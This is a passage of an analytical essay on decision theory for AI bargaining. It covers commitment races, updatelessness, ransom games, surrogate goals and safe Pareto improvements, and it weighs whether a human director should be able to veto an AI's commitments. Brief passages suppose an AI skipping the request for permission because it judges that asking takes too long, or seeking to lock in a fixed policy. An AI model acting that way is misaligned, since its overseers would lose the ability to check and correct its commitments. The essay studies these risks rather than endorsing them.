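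### The choice of prior

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues more generally that updatelessness moves the difficulty of bargaining into the choice of prior. An agent that lets its actions depend on what others do can respond sensibly to them but can also be exploited, while one that ignores what others do avoids such exploitation but may be badly wrong about them. Soto thinks no rule for balancing these risks works whatever an agent believes. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt incompatible policies, each of which looks best to the agent that chose it. One can try to include more possibilities in the prior, but he thinks it will still cover far less than an agent needs to know before committing to something forever.

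The forum entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by Abram Demski in 2026, makes a similar point. Updateless decision theory works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, but in some senses it doesn't learn. Suppose a stranger who can predict the AI has tossed a fair coin. He would have given it $1,000 on tails if he foresaw that it would pay him $100 on heads. The coin landed heads, and he asks for the $100. An updateless AI pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. If the stranger comes back every week with the same offer about the same toss, the AI pays every week and loses $5,200 in a year, because it still gives half its weight to a result that it knows did not happen.

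Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they react to it in the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty remains because the agent must still decide in advance which information its actions will depend on, and it can decide wrongly. In the ransom example, the AI can read every report about threateners that reaches it and still be stuck with a promise to pay.

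A commenter on Soto's post suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on anything it works out by thinking but remains updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have reason to avoid thinking, so a commitment race would at least not push it into deciding early. It could still leave the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Soto doubts that thinking and observing are sharply distinct. He also worries that other agents may not follow the rule and could take advantage of those who do. The commenter accepted that the compromise would sometimes lose out, but preferred this to the mess of being updateless about logic.

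Another proposal is to take the risk of resisting a bully often enough that he would have done better to cooperate. If the other driver has committed to going straight, one should sometimes go straight too. In the extortion game, a company could refuse slightly more than two-thirds of the time. A threatener who has to carry out every threat that fails would then expect to lose slightly more than he gained (at exactly two-thirds he would break even, since 10 × 1/3 = 5 × 2/3). The company's expected loss to an unconditional threatener would fall from 100 to about 70, so resisting would be worthwhile until *f* reached about 0.14. Soto answers that the other side may have a different idea of what cooperation requires, and may have committed to punishing anyone who insists on a rival idea. Whether the risk is worth taking depends, again, on one's prior.

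Soto's main point still seems to hold after these exchanges, but he doesn't conclude that bargaining is hopeless. He expects almost all deliberation to be mostly safe in practice, and he expects agents to do much better once they know what sort of opponents they face. That favours the director, because if thinking longer is usually safe, an AI that wants to commit tonight is probably overestimating the risk of waiting.

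### Open-minded updatelessness

An AI may make some of its worst commitments because it overlooked a possibility. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways an updateless agent might respond when it later thinks of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores it and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent uses it to work out what prior it should have had at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

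Suppose Alice commits to never swerving, and it hasn't yet occurred to her that her opponent might be crazy. She expects every opponent to foresee her commitment and swerve, but then she sees one driving straight at her. If she is closed-minded, she drives on, and she crashes if he really is crazy. If she is open-minded, she works out how likely she should have thought crazy opponents were, and swerves if the answer is above 1/10. This differs from ordinary updating because she asks what she should have believed before the game began, not how likely the opponent in front of her is to be crazy.

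Unfortunately, a normal opponent can exploit her open-mindedness. He drives straight at her to put the idea of crazy drivers into her head, and she swerves and loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best from the revised starting point and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best from the revised starting point, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it.

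If the company's AI must become updateless, the director has good reason to insist on the open-minded kind. She should also expect the AI to ask later to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest several reasons why an open-minded agent might want this. Open-mindedness may take more computing power, or the agent may fear that it will lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it more effective as a commitment. This last reason comes from the commitment race again, and a director who approved the change because of it would lose most of what she had gained by insisting on open-mindedness.

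### Errors that an AI may not outgrow

An AI that commits to staying open-minded can still lock in a mistake through how it defines that commitment. Suppose it commits to doing whatever the wisest version of its present self would have wanted, and defines wisdom as having the right prior. If it later decides that rational belief isn't a matter of priors at all, it would still be bound by the theory it has abandoned. It could avoid this by promising to accept any refinement a wiser self would endorse, but nobody has a good account of what "wiser" means here.

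The problem extends to decisions with no deadline. An AI might have centuries to decide whether to trade with a distant civilisation, but its choice would still depend on its views about what makes a belief rational or which decision theory is right. If the first powerful AIs start with poor views on such questions, they may pass them on to the successors they design, so it is risky to put off all the philosophy until AIs are cleverer.

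Greater intelligence might not correct a bad choice of decision theory. An engineer with a false theory of bridges will eventually see a bridge collapse, but causalists and evidentialists disagree even about whether leaving Newcomb's problem with $1,000 is a failure. DTBench, a test of how well AI models reason about such problems, treats skill and attitude separately. Epoch AI, which publishes results from the test, scores models only on the 407 questions that have objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still hold views that its owners would regret.

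Training can also change these attitudes without giving the model a better argument. After reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, the language model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. The training compared each answer with others from the same model and rewarded those that scored above average. A defector always scored at least the average, even though a group of defectors scored worse than a group of cooperators.

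This is a reason not to let an AI make its current decision theory permanent. But the long dispute over Newcomb's problem suggests that the director's attitudes don't correct themselves either. A veto preserves the chance to decide better later, and she would waste that chance if she simply replaced the AI's untested theory with her own.

### What delay costs

Delay can hurt the company in a race, because a rival may commit while the director is still reading the AI's proposal and leave the company to swerve or crash. Alice's figures show roughly when this matters. Suppose a share *f* of rivals will commit whatever the company does, while the rest wait to see whether it commits. If the company commits at once, it loses 10*f* on average. If it waits and stays flexible, it loses 1, because every rival will make it swerve. Committing at once is therefore better only if fewer than one rival in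 ten will commit regardless.

The more rivals rush to commit, the more likely a company that also rushes is to make a commitment that conflicts with one of theirs. This weakens the usual argument for hurrying, which is that everyone else is hurrying too. The case for rushing is stronger when most rivals are cautious, perhaps because they have human approvers of their own. A veto would then be hard to sustain, since each company could gain by being the only one without it.

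The director would not necessarily help by approving commitments faster, either. The timing that matters in Kokotajlo's sense is the order in which agents learn about one another, so a week's delay may do no harm if no rival can observe or predict the company during that week. But if rivals can predict the director, they may know before the AI asks that she will refuse.

If future superintelligences could easily solve the problem of commitment races, the company would have all the more reason to leave commitments to a wiser successor instead of letting its present AI make them. Soto attributes to Yudkowsky the view that superintelligences will be clever enough to avoid these races and reach agreements that leave no gains unclaimed. Soto is doubtful because the task gets harder as the players get smarter. An AI that improves at Go finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy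 of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, and also better ways to trick one another into accepting a smaller share. They will coordinate easily only if their ability to cooperate grows much faster than their ability to trick one another, which nobody has shown.

A more serious weakness is that humans can make bad commitments too. Developers might train an AI to insist on whatever division they consider fair, without asking what happens when it meets an AI trained on a different view. They would then have set up the 105-unit dispute themselves. A director could make the same mistake only if she can order commitments as well as block them. Even the power to block can do harm if she tends to give in under pressure, because threateners can predict that too.

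The veto also works only on commitments the director knows about. Unless the company can detect a change in how the AI reasons, it must rely on the AI to ask permission, and an AI in a race might persuade itself that asking would take too long.

### A waiting period before commitments bind

A possible remedy is to delay when commitments become binding. Under a proposed protocol called Boomerang, agents publish their commitments in a shared registry and can withdraw them until a fixed period has passed. The agent that published later may make its final decision depend on the earlier agent's. Both submit these decisions in scrambled form and reveal them only after the deadline, so neither can use an early announcement to pressure the other.

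Suppose two drivers lose 100 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. The waiting period is one minute. Alice publishes a commitment to go straight, and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen hers, does the same. In ordinary Chicken, they would now crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice keeps hers, so Bob withdraws and loses 20 instead of 100.

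They can do even better by using the minute to bargain. Another rule lets Alice condition her decision on a later offer from Bob. He offers to pay her 1 and publicly admit she is the braver driver if they both stop. She ends up with 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20. Such bargains resemble safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off.

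The protocol lets the agents reconsider, but a human approver could use the same period. The AI would publish its commitment immediately to keep its place in the queue, and the director would have until the deadline to veto it. She could then slow the AI down without automatically losing the race, provided the period was long enough for a person to understand the proposal.

Getting everyone to use such a registry would be hard, because an agent that wanted to bind itself at once could do so elsewhere. The registry would have to be easier to use or more credible than the alternatives. A ruthless agent that published second might also refuse to back down, hoping that others would do so next time. And a registry can't help with commitments whose audience never consults it. A distant civilisation can't look up what the company has published, and thieves who tested a stolen copy last month have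 already made their forecast.

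## The case that a human approver invites extortion

The veto has worked best where the AI wanted to give something away and the director wanted to keep it. A ransom demand can reverse their positions, with the AI refusing and the director tempted to pay.

### How often an approver can give in

In the extortion game described earlier, the company loses 10 if it pays and 100 if it refuses and the thieves carry out their threat. The thieves gain 10 if they are paid and lose 5 if they carry out the threat. Suppose the AI always refuses, but the director orders payment with probability *q*. Once a demand arrives, she has a reason to pay, because losing 10 looks much better than losing 100.

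The thieves decide whether to send the demand before they know what she will do. Their expected gain is

10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5

which is positive if *q* is above one third. If they send the demand, the company expects to lose 10*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 − 90*q*. If they don't, it loses nothing.

| Chance that the director pays (*q*) | Thieves' expected gain from a demand | Company's expected loss |
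|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.33 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 0.1 | 69.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

The company's loss jumps from 0 to about 70 at the threshold and then falls steadily to 10. The worst director is therefore one who gives in slightly more than a third of the time. She pays often enough to make demands profitable, but she still refuses nearly two thirds of them, and each refusal costs the company 100. A director who always paid would cost it only 10. The threshold follows from the payoffs and doesn't come from any author's discussion of vetoes, but it illustrates the simplest case against the approver, which is that a person who usually refuses but sometimes gives in can do more damage than one who always gives in.

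The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the thieves always carry out their threat when they are refused. If they did so only half the time, demands would become profitable once *q* passed 0.2, because the thieves would lose less from a refusal. Just above that point, the company's loss would be about 42. The director would still be tempted to pay, since the company would lose an average of 50 by refusing.

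The other assumption is that the thieves can estimate how often the joint system pays, but not what the director will do on a given day. If they could foresee each decision, they would send only demands she would meet, and the company would never lose more than 10. If they knew only the average for the company's industry, they would send demands even to a director who never paid, and each demand would cost the company 100. So wavering does the most harm when outsiders know that a director wavers but can't predict her individual decisions.

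One third is also a generous limit, because the thieves choose how much to ask for. If the director pays one demand in five whatever its size, the thieves lose money by demanding 10 but profit by demanding anything over 20. If they demand 90, they profit even if she pays just over 5% of the time. She would have to refuse much more often as the demands grew, although paying any amount below 100 would still look better to her than losing 100.

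### Whether paying is rational

Schwarz thinks the victim in the $1 blackmail example should obviously pay. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting her victims but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse may receive a demand. If he refuses, he ruins himself for nothing, since he will never be in a similar situation again and has nobody to deter.

A shipping company, by contrast, can expect more demands. If other thieves will hear what happened, even a causalist has some reason to refuse. But ransoms are often secret, and a director who thinks she can keep this one quiet is in nearly the situation Schwarz describes.

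Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal with a case in which a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each, unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. A victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory pays when he receives a blackmail letter, so she can safely start the program against him. A victim who follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if his decision procedure produced a refusal. He refuses, because the blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and left him alone.

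The functional agent refuses even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser's expected loss is then 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, while someone who would pay always loses $1,000. At an error rate of 0.11%, the refuser's expected loss is $1,100, and the functional agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, apparently a slip.) For the company, the limit is an error rate of 10%, which is also the share of unconditional threateners above which an updateless agent pays.

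Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. If two people receive the same blackmail letter, the one who pays does far better than the one who refuses. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should also count the letters never sent to an agent known to refuse, but points out that the best design depends on the environment. If someone punished agents for following functional decision theory, it would be a mistake to build an agent that follows it.

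Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. They claim only that their theory does at least as well as its rivals when the outcome depends on what an agent does in the dilemma at hand, not on how she decides. Schwarz thinks this idea of fairness unduly favors their theory. A causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair because its outcome depends partly on a box whose contents the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal test of fairness.

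Schwarz also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to go badly wrong. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist, so under the theory he should have children, and he is miserable. Another difficulty is that applying the theory requires working out what would be true if a mathematical function gave an output it doesn't give. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a good account of how to reason from one. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the main open problem for their theory.

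Like the engineer, the company decides before any demand arrives who will have the power to pay, so it can avoid much of this dispute. One can think that the director should pay if she has the letter and is able to, and also that the company should never have put her in that position.

A recent proposal separates the two questions in a similar way by treating functional decision theory as a theory of commitment. Causalists and their critics both accept early precommitment, so the proposal is to resolve now to act in every future situation as one would have wanted to bind oneself to act. Decision theory would then be used to determine which choice is rational, and commitment theory to determine when to bind one's future self to do something else.

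The resolution can be very hard to keep. In a variant of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, a woman must take one of two boxes. She can see a live bomb in the left box, while the right one will cover her home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there only if he foresaw that she would take the right box on seeing it. Someone resolved to take the left box would almost certainly have found it empty, but a woman who had made that resolution and still saw the bomb would have to take it and burn to death. On the commitment reading, nobody has to call this rational, because she is keeping a promise to her past self that has turned out terribly.

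It is an open question whether any real person could do that. A finance director facing the loss of her company's records probably could not, and she has not made the resolution that the AI may have made.

### Retro Blackmail

Removing the director would not help if the AI itself reasoned causally. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses a case called Retro Blackmail to show that such an AI might not rewrite itself to refuse extortion.

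A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code. He can release a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the AI has a chance to change itself so that it can never pay. The researcher knows this and takes it into account.

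The AI would be safe if it were the kind of system that makes the change, because the researcher could work this out from the original code. But a causal AI regards the copy's behaviour as independent of its own and considers two possibilities:

- If the copy would make the change, the researcher will leave the AI alone whatever it does now.
- If the copy would not, the virus is coming, and it is better to lose $100 million than $150 million.

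The change never helps and may cost $50 million, so the AI leaves itself as it is. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI were sure that the copy would decline the change, it would even pay up to $49 million to stop someone from making the change. With the company's figures, a causal AI that was sure a demand was coming would pay almost 90 to avoid a rule against paying 10.

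The failure occurs only when the prediction rests on an earlier version of the AI, because a causal reasoner accepts commitments made before the copying. An updateless agent, which chooses a whole policy in advance, resists ordinary blackmail but not this kind if it still evaluates policies by their causal effects. To resist this kind, it would also have to treat its own choice and the copy's as outputs of the same algorithm, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* acknowledges that nobody has fully formalised how to do that.

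If an AI's weights have been stolen and it can't tell a real demand from one of the thieves' tests, it may reason that it is probably the copy, in which case refusing could cause the thieves to leave the company alone. Even a causal AI that cared about the company's money might then refuse. The director can't reason this way, since nobody has copied her and she knows the demand on her desk is real.

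But nobody has copied her, and that gives her an opportunity. She was right that nothing she signs today can change what the thieves learned about the AI last month, but to predict the joint system they also need to predict her, and they may still be doing so. If she publicly gives up her power to order payments before they decide whether to send a demand, she may cause them to choose another target. A director who accepts only causal reasons could therefore have a good reason to give up that power, even though she sees none for binding the AI.

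### Negotiators who cannot concede

A long tradition in the study of bargaining suggests that needing someone else's consent can be an advantage, though the approver has looked like a liability so far. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer whose board has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 for a house. If the board can't meet again for months and the seller knows it, the buyer gets the house for $16,000, even if it is worth $20,000 to him, unless the seller has already committed to a higher price. American officials gain a similar advantage when the law fixes their position and Congress will not return in time to change it.

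Schelling applies the idea to extortion as well. If a country's trade negotiators are allowed to discuss only cheese and cars, they can't respond to a threat of punitive tariffs on some unrelated product, so making the threat has little point. He also mentions trucks with signs that say the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who can't open the doors.

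Putnam (1988) makes a related point about diplomacy, which he describes as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with foreign governments, but people at home must then ratify the result. The win-set is his term for the agreements they would ratify. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can honestly say that her side would never accept a worse deal. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. But if the win-set is too small, there may be no deal at all. Putnam thinks war over the Falklands became virtually inevitable once it was clear that no agreement was acceptable to both Britain and Argentina.

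Schelling's board and Putnam's senators can block a concession, so their example supports giving a director the power to forbid payments, but not the power to order them. If the director could order payments, thieves could bypass the AI and take their demands to the director, as they could if the truck driver's employer were sitting beside him with the key. The example also doesn't support a veto on promises to refuse, because such promises are the kind of self-binding that Schelling recommends.

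Even the power to forbid payments helps only if the director is firm enough. Putnam notes that people voting on an agreement compare it with having none, and the less they would lose without one, the harder they are to satisfy. For many senators, rejecting the canal treaty meant keeping the canal. For the director, rejecting a ransom means losing 100, so she would approve any payment up to that amount, and the thieves will not believe an AI that says she would never agree to 10.

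Suppose the AI reasons causally and wants to pay every demand, and the director blocks half the payments. The company then loses an average of 55 per demand, compared with 10 if she blocked none. She protects the company only if she blocks more than two thirds of payments, because demands then stop being profitable.

The number of approvers also matters. If two directors must both consent to a payment, and each independently agrees half the time, the company pays only a quarter of demands and the thieves stay away. Putnam likewise observes that requiring a larger majority shrinks the win-set. Adding a second director has the opposite effect if either can order a payment alone. If each would do so one time in five, the company pays 36% of the time, which is just over the threshold, and its expected loss rises from 0 to about 68.

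Schelling sees a further weakness in relying on other people. Suppose the buyer bets someone $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. He can't accept a price of $19,000, because losing the bet would bring his total to $24,000. But the seller can offer the other bettor a small sum to cancel the bet, warning that he will otherwise sell for $16,000 and the bettor will win nothing. A seller can approach an approver in the same way, and an approver such as a finance director is easy to find.

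The company could try to make conceding expensive for the director. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, develops Schelling's idea that the power to commit comes from what a party would lose by backing down. In the ransom game, refusing would look better to her once the demand arrived only if the company had to forfeit more than 90 whenever it paid. The recipient of the forfeited money should be hard to reach or, as Schelling suggests for a similar scheme, have a reputation for never renegotiating. An insurer with many clients might qualify, since renegotiating once would invite demands against all of them.

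A commitment that the approver might undo is still worth something in ordinary bargaining. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur studies parties who try to commit before talks begin but may later find themselves free to compromise. As both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a general version of the Nash bargaining solution, so they still divide the gains from a deal. But a target of extortion has no gains to divide, and if its commitment is too weak, it faces a demand that a stronger commitment would have prevented.

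### Fixed defences against bullying

Schwarz suggests that changing what an agent cares about can also make her firm. A causal reasoner with enough pride or vengefulness would rather suffer than submit, so she refuses without needing an unusual decision theory. In the company's game, she would have to value not giving in at more than 90. The company could look for such a director, but her temperament would deter the thieves only if they knew about it.

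Kokotajlo, who described the danger of commitment races, has made a similar suggestion for AIs. An AI could choose by consequences in most matters but have a fixed rule against letting anyone exploit it. One part of the system would check every plan for signs of exploitation and reject any that looked suspicious. An adversary might find a form of exploitation that the check missed, but Kokotajlo doubts that this would matter much unless the adversary were far more intelligent than the AI or could simulate it in detail. Thieves with a copy of the AI's weights could simulate it in this way.

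He argues that such defences change bullies' incentives. If many targets have fixed defences, a bully wastes resources and gets into damaging fights, and the others may even join forces against him. If thieves can't tell which companies would refuse, then with the payoffs used here, random demands stop being profitable once more than two thirds of companies refuse. This also protects the companies that would have paid, which is part of the reasoning behind bans on ransom payments. If fewer companies refuse, the demands continue and each refusal costs 100, so an individual company may be reluctant to go first.

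One critic objected that fixed defences work only if bullies respond to incentives. A bully may have bound itself to punish refusal before learning anything about its targets, for the same reason that the targets bound themselves to refuse. Kokotajlo accepted that nobody can exploit an agent who never gives in, but added that such an agent may still suffer badly. He thinks the defences could do more harm than good if there are enough bullies of this kind.

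Another participant in the discussion argued that people often give in to threats, so AIs that learn from people or defer to them may be no better at resisting. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that deferred to humans would resist threats about as well as those humans do. He thinks that if AI development leads to terrible conflict, there is a good chance it will happen this way. He is still fairly optimistic overall. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. That is less reassuring when the extortionist is beyond the reach of any government. The other participant added that future extortionists might also make more ambitious demands, such as that their victims build an AI loyal to the extortionist and hand over control.

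### Approving a refusal policy in advance

These arguments suggest a compromise. The director could approve a policy of refusing ransoms before any demand arrives, and the company could then take away everyone's power to pay. She would still use her judgment, but while nobody was threatening her. Schelling stresses that a target should show its obstinacy before the threatener commits himself, because showing it afterwards does no good.

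If the policy works, *q* falls to zero and thieves who can predict what the company will do leave it alone. The policy may also make the director safer, because thieves have less reason to threaten her personally if she can't release the money. Schelling makes a similar point about the compulsory secret ballot, which protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted.

A strictly causal director might object that the policy won't deter thieves who have already decided to send a demand, and that it raises the company's loss from each of them from 10 to 100. But the policy also deters thieves who haven't decided yet, each of whom would have cost the company 10. She should therefore approve it if she expects it to deter more than nine of them for each thief who has already decided. By her own reasoning, she would do even better to exempt those who have already decided, but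 other thieves would see that the company had paid and might hope to be exempted too.

The policy is expensive when deterrence fails. If more than 10% of potential threateners are either unconditional threateners or thieves who misjudge it, the policy costs the company more than paying every demand would.

The company may therefore want an exception for disasters. If thieves could do 2,000 of damage by sabotaging its ships' navigation, and misjudged the company only 1% of the time, refusing would cost an average of 20. But an exception for the worst threats would encourage thieves to make them. If the policy allowed payment whenever the threatened damage exceeded 1,000, thieves who found out would threaten more than that. Schelling notes that a threat is never too large to work as a deterrent unless its size makes it hard to believe. Reducing the damage is a better answer where possible.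 If good backups cut the cost of an attack from 100 to 8, a director who could pay the thieves 10 would no longer want to.

The policy also raises again the question of which demands count as extortion. Under pressure, the director will be tempted to classify a ransom demand as an ordinary business dispute. Schelling advises leaving as little discretion as possible in a threat, for much the same reason. A rule that a bank must refuse all large payments to new accounts for 90 days would be crude, but the bank would not have to interpret anything.

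A permanent policy would bring back the dangers of early commitment, but one that the director could revoke at any moment would hardly be a commitment. The company could let her revoke the policy only for future demands. She could then correct a mistaken policy but couldn't use the change to escape a threat already made. Having revocation take effect after a delay would be a weaker safeguard, because thieves holding stolen files could set a deadline after the delay ended.

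Finally, the thieves have to believe that the company can't pay. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that advanced AIs may be too opaque for others to verify their intentions. Even a system that has made itself easy to inspect might have changed something elsewhere beforehand. A separate mechanism that is simple enough for outsiders to understand, such as a lock on the company's bank account, would be more convincing than a promise in the AI's code, provided that the director can't open the lock.

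## The case that a veto blocks useful commitments

A veto that stops the company from paying extortionists can also stop it from paying people who have helped it. Some promises are very valuable to whoever makes them, but only if they are binding, because keeping them looks like a waste of money by the time they fall due.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1 million.

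Once the traveller is safely in the city, paying gains her nothing. A causal agent keeps the money because the rescue has already happened. An evidential agent keeps it too, because she already knows that she was rescued. The driver usually foresees this and leaves without them. The expected losses are:

- A traveller who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- A traveller who would not: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

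An updateless agent pays for this reason. So does anyone who values keeping her word at more than $1,000, whatever her decision theory.

Suppose one of the company's ships is drifting towards rocks. A tug captain offers to tow it for $1 million, payable in port, on terms that no court would enforce. A causal director has no objection to the AI's promise to pay, because the promise causes the tow. But if she can still forbid the payment once the ship is in port, she will, because paying would then gain the company nothing. A captain who expects this will not tow the ship, and the company will lose it because of the same firm refusal to approve payments that protected it from thieves.

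Wavering has different effects in the two cases. If the tow costs the captain $400,000, he profits on average if the chance of payment is above 40%. The thieves in the ransom game profited on average if that chance was above one third. A company that paid half of all such requests, without distinguishing rescuers from extortionists, would therefore get both tows and ransom demands, while one that paid fewer than a third would get neither.

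In the tow example, the company could give the $1 million to a third party who releases it when the ship reaches port. The director would then decide only once, before the tow, when her own causal reasoning favours paying.

### Diverting a threat

Binding promises might also reduce the damage that threats do, through safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI changes the parties' strategies so that each party does at least as well as it would have under the original ones, for every combination of original strategies in some set. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes the rough idea as making conflict less harmful while bargaining as if it were just as harmful. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair. Disagreement about fairness was the problem for the two AIs that together claimed 105 units of computing power when only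 90 were available.

One kind of SPI is a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what the agent really values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells the AI agent that makes decisions for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses, she burns her $100 and Bob loses nothing.

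The same method works in the ransom game. Suppose the AI pays half of all demands and adopts the goal of stopping thieves from burning 4 units of their own money. It then treats a threat to burn that money exactly as it treats a threat to the company's records.

| Threat | Company's expected loss | Thieves' expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the company's records | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
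| Burn 4 of their own money | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 |

Both sides do better with the second threat. If the thieves had to burn 5, they would have no reason to switch, so the surrogate should be slightly cheaper for them. DiGiovanni suggests a bigger discount if threateners doubt that the target will respond as promised. But a discount also makes extortion more attractive. When a failed threat costs only 4, demands become profitable once the company pays more than about 29% of them, rather than 33%. A company that paid 30% of demands would then receive demands it would otherwise have avoided.

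A surrogate goal could also help a company that never pays. It loses 100 to each unconditional threatener, but would lose nothing to one who burned money instead. The surrogate goal would not help against an enemy whose real aim was to hurt the company.

### Keeping the surrogate credible

The diversion works only if the thieves believe the AI would pay to stop them burning their own money. A director who can forbid payments makes this hard to believe. She might well approve a payment of 10 to save the company's records, but she would refuse to pay thieves who threatened to burn their own money. If the thieves expect that, they will go back to threatening the records.

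An AI could have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a language model which knew it faced a surrogate threat would be less inclined to give in, because it would know that no real harm was coming. One of their methods therefore splits the decision into three steps. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates the message, under a separate prompt, into the ordinary threat that the surrogate replaced. The model then decides how to respond under a third prompt, which doesn't mention surrogate goals.

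They tested this and other methods on older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in 101 scenarios. The three-step method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) both made the models respond to surrogate threats much as they usually respond to real ones. Simply explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked much worse.

The company could try something similar with the director by having someone translate each demand before it reaches her. She would have to agree in advance to have information withheld from her, and the thieves would have to know about the arrangement.

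She would also have good reason to ask for tests before approving a surrogate goal. An AI that took its new goal too seriously might waste money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' chance of intervening by at most about 5 percentage points on average, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9.

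### Token games and simulated wars

Other SPIs change what happens when bargaining fails. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Bob has a third option, conceding outright, which gives Alice 8 and him nothing. He would never choose it because swerving always gives him more. Before they play, the two agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, reveal the papers together, and let the papers determine what they do.

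| Choices | Ordinary game (Alice, Bob) | With the agreement (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the last three cases, Bob concedes and Alice gives him 3, 5 or 4 of her 8. If both papers have "dare" on them, Alice and Bob crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

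Every payoff under the agreement is half the old one plus 2.5, so the two games have the same strategic structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume people would play them the same way. Alice and Bob can then both accept the agreement even if each expects to win the ordinary game. If an outside party is willing to bet on the result, such agreements exist in essentially every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

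Simulated conflict applies the idea to war. Each side makes the demands it would have made anyway, but if the demands clash, both honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni describes a related agreement between two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They keep these demands but agree that, if neither gives way, they will fight without the device. If either refuses to agree to this, the other acts on its original plan.

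These agreements have the same weakness as the hitchhiker's promise. Once the papers are on the table, Alice has 8 and sees no benefit in giving Bob 5. The loser of a simulated war must hand over real assets even though no real war was fought. A director who could veto the handover would be tempted to do it, and a rival who foresaw this would not agree to the simulation.

Commitments can be designed so that a breach is easy to spot. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that rely on promises others can check by watching what the players do. If the director overruled the AI, the rival would see it. That might deter her in a routine dispute between firms, but perhaps not when the company's survival was at stake.

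### The order of commitments

A party can reasonably turn down an SPI even though everyone would gain if all sides adopted it. An AI that expects any retaliation to target a surrogate goal may demand more than it otherwise would, just as insurance can make people careless. The other side will want some assurance that this hasn't happened.

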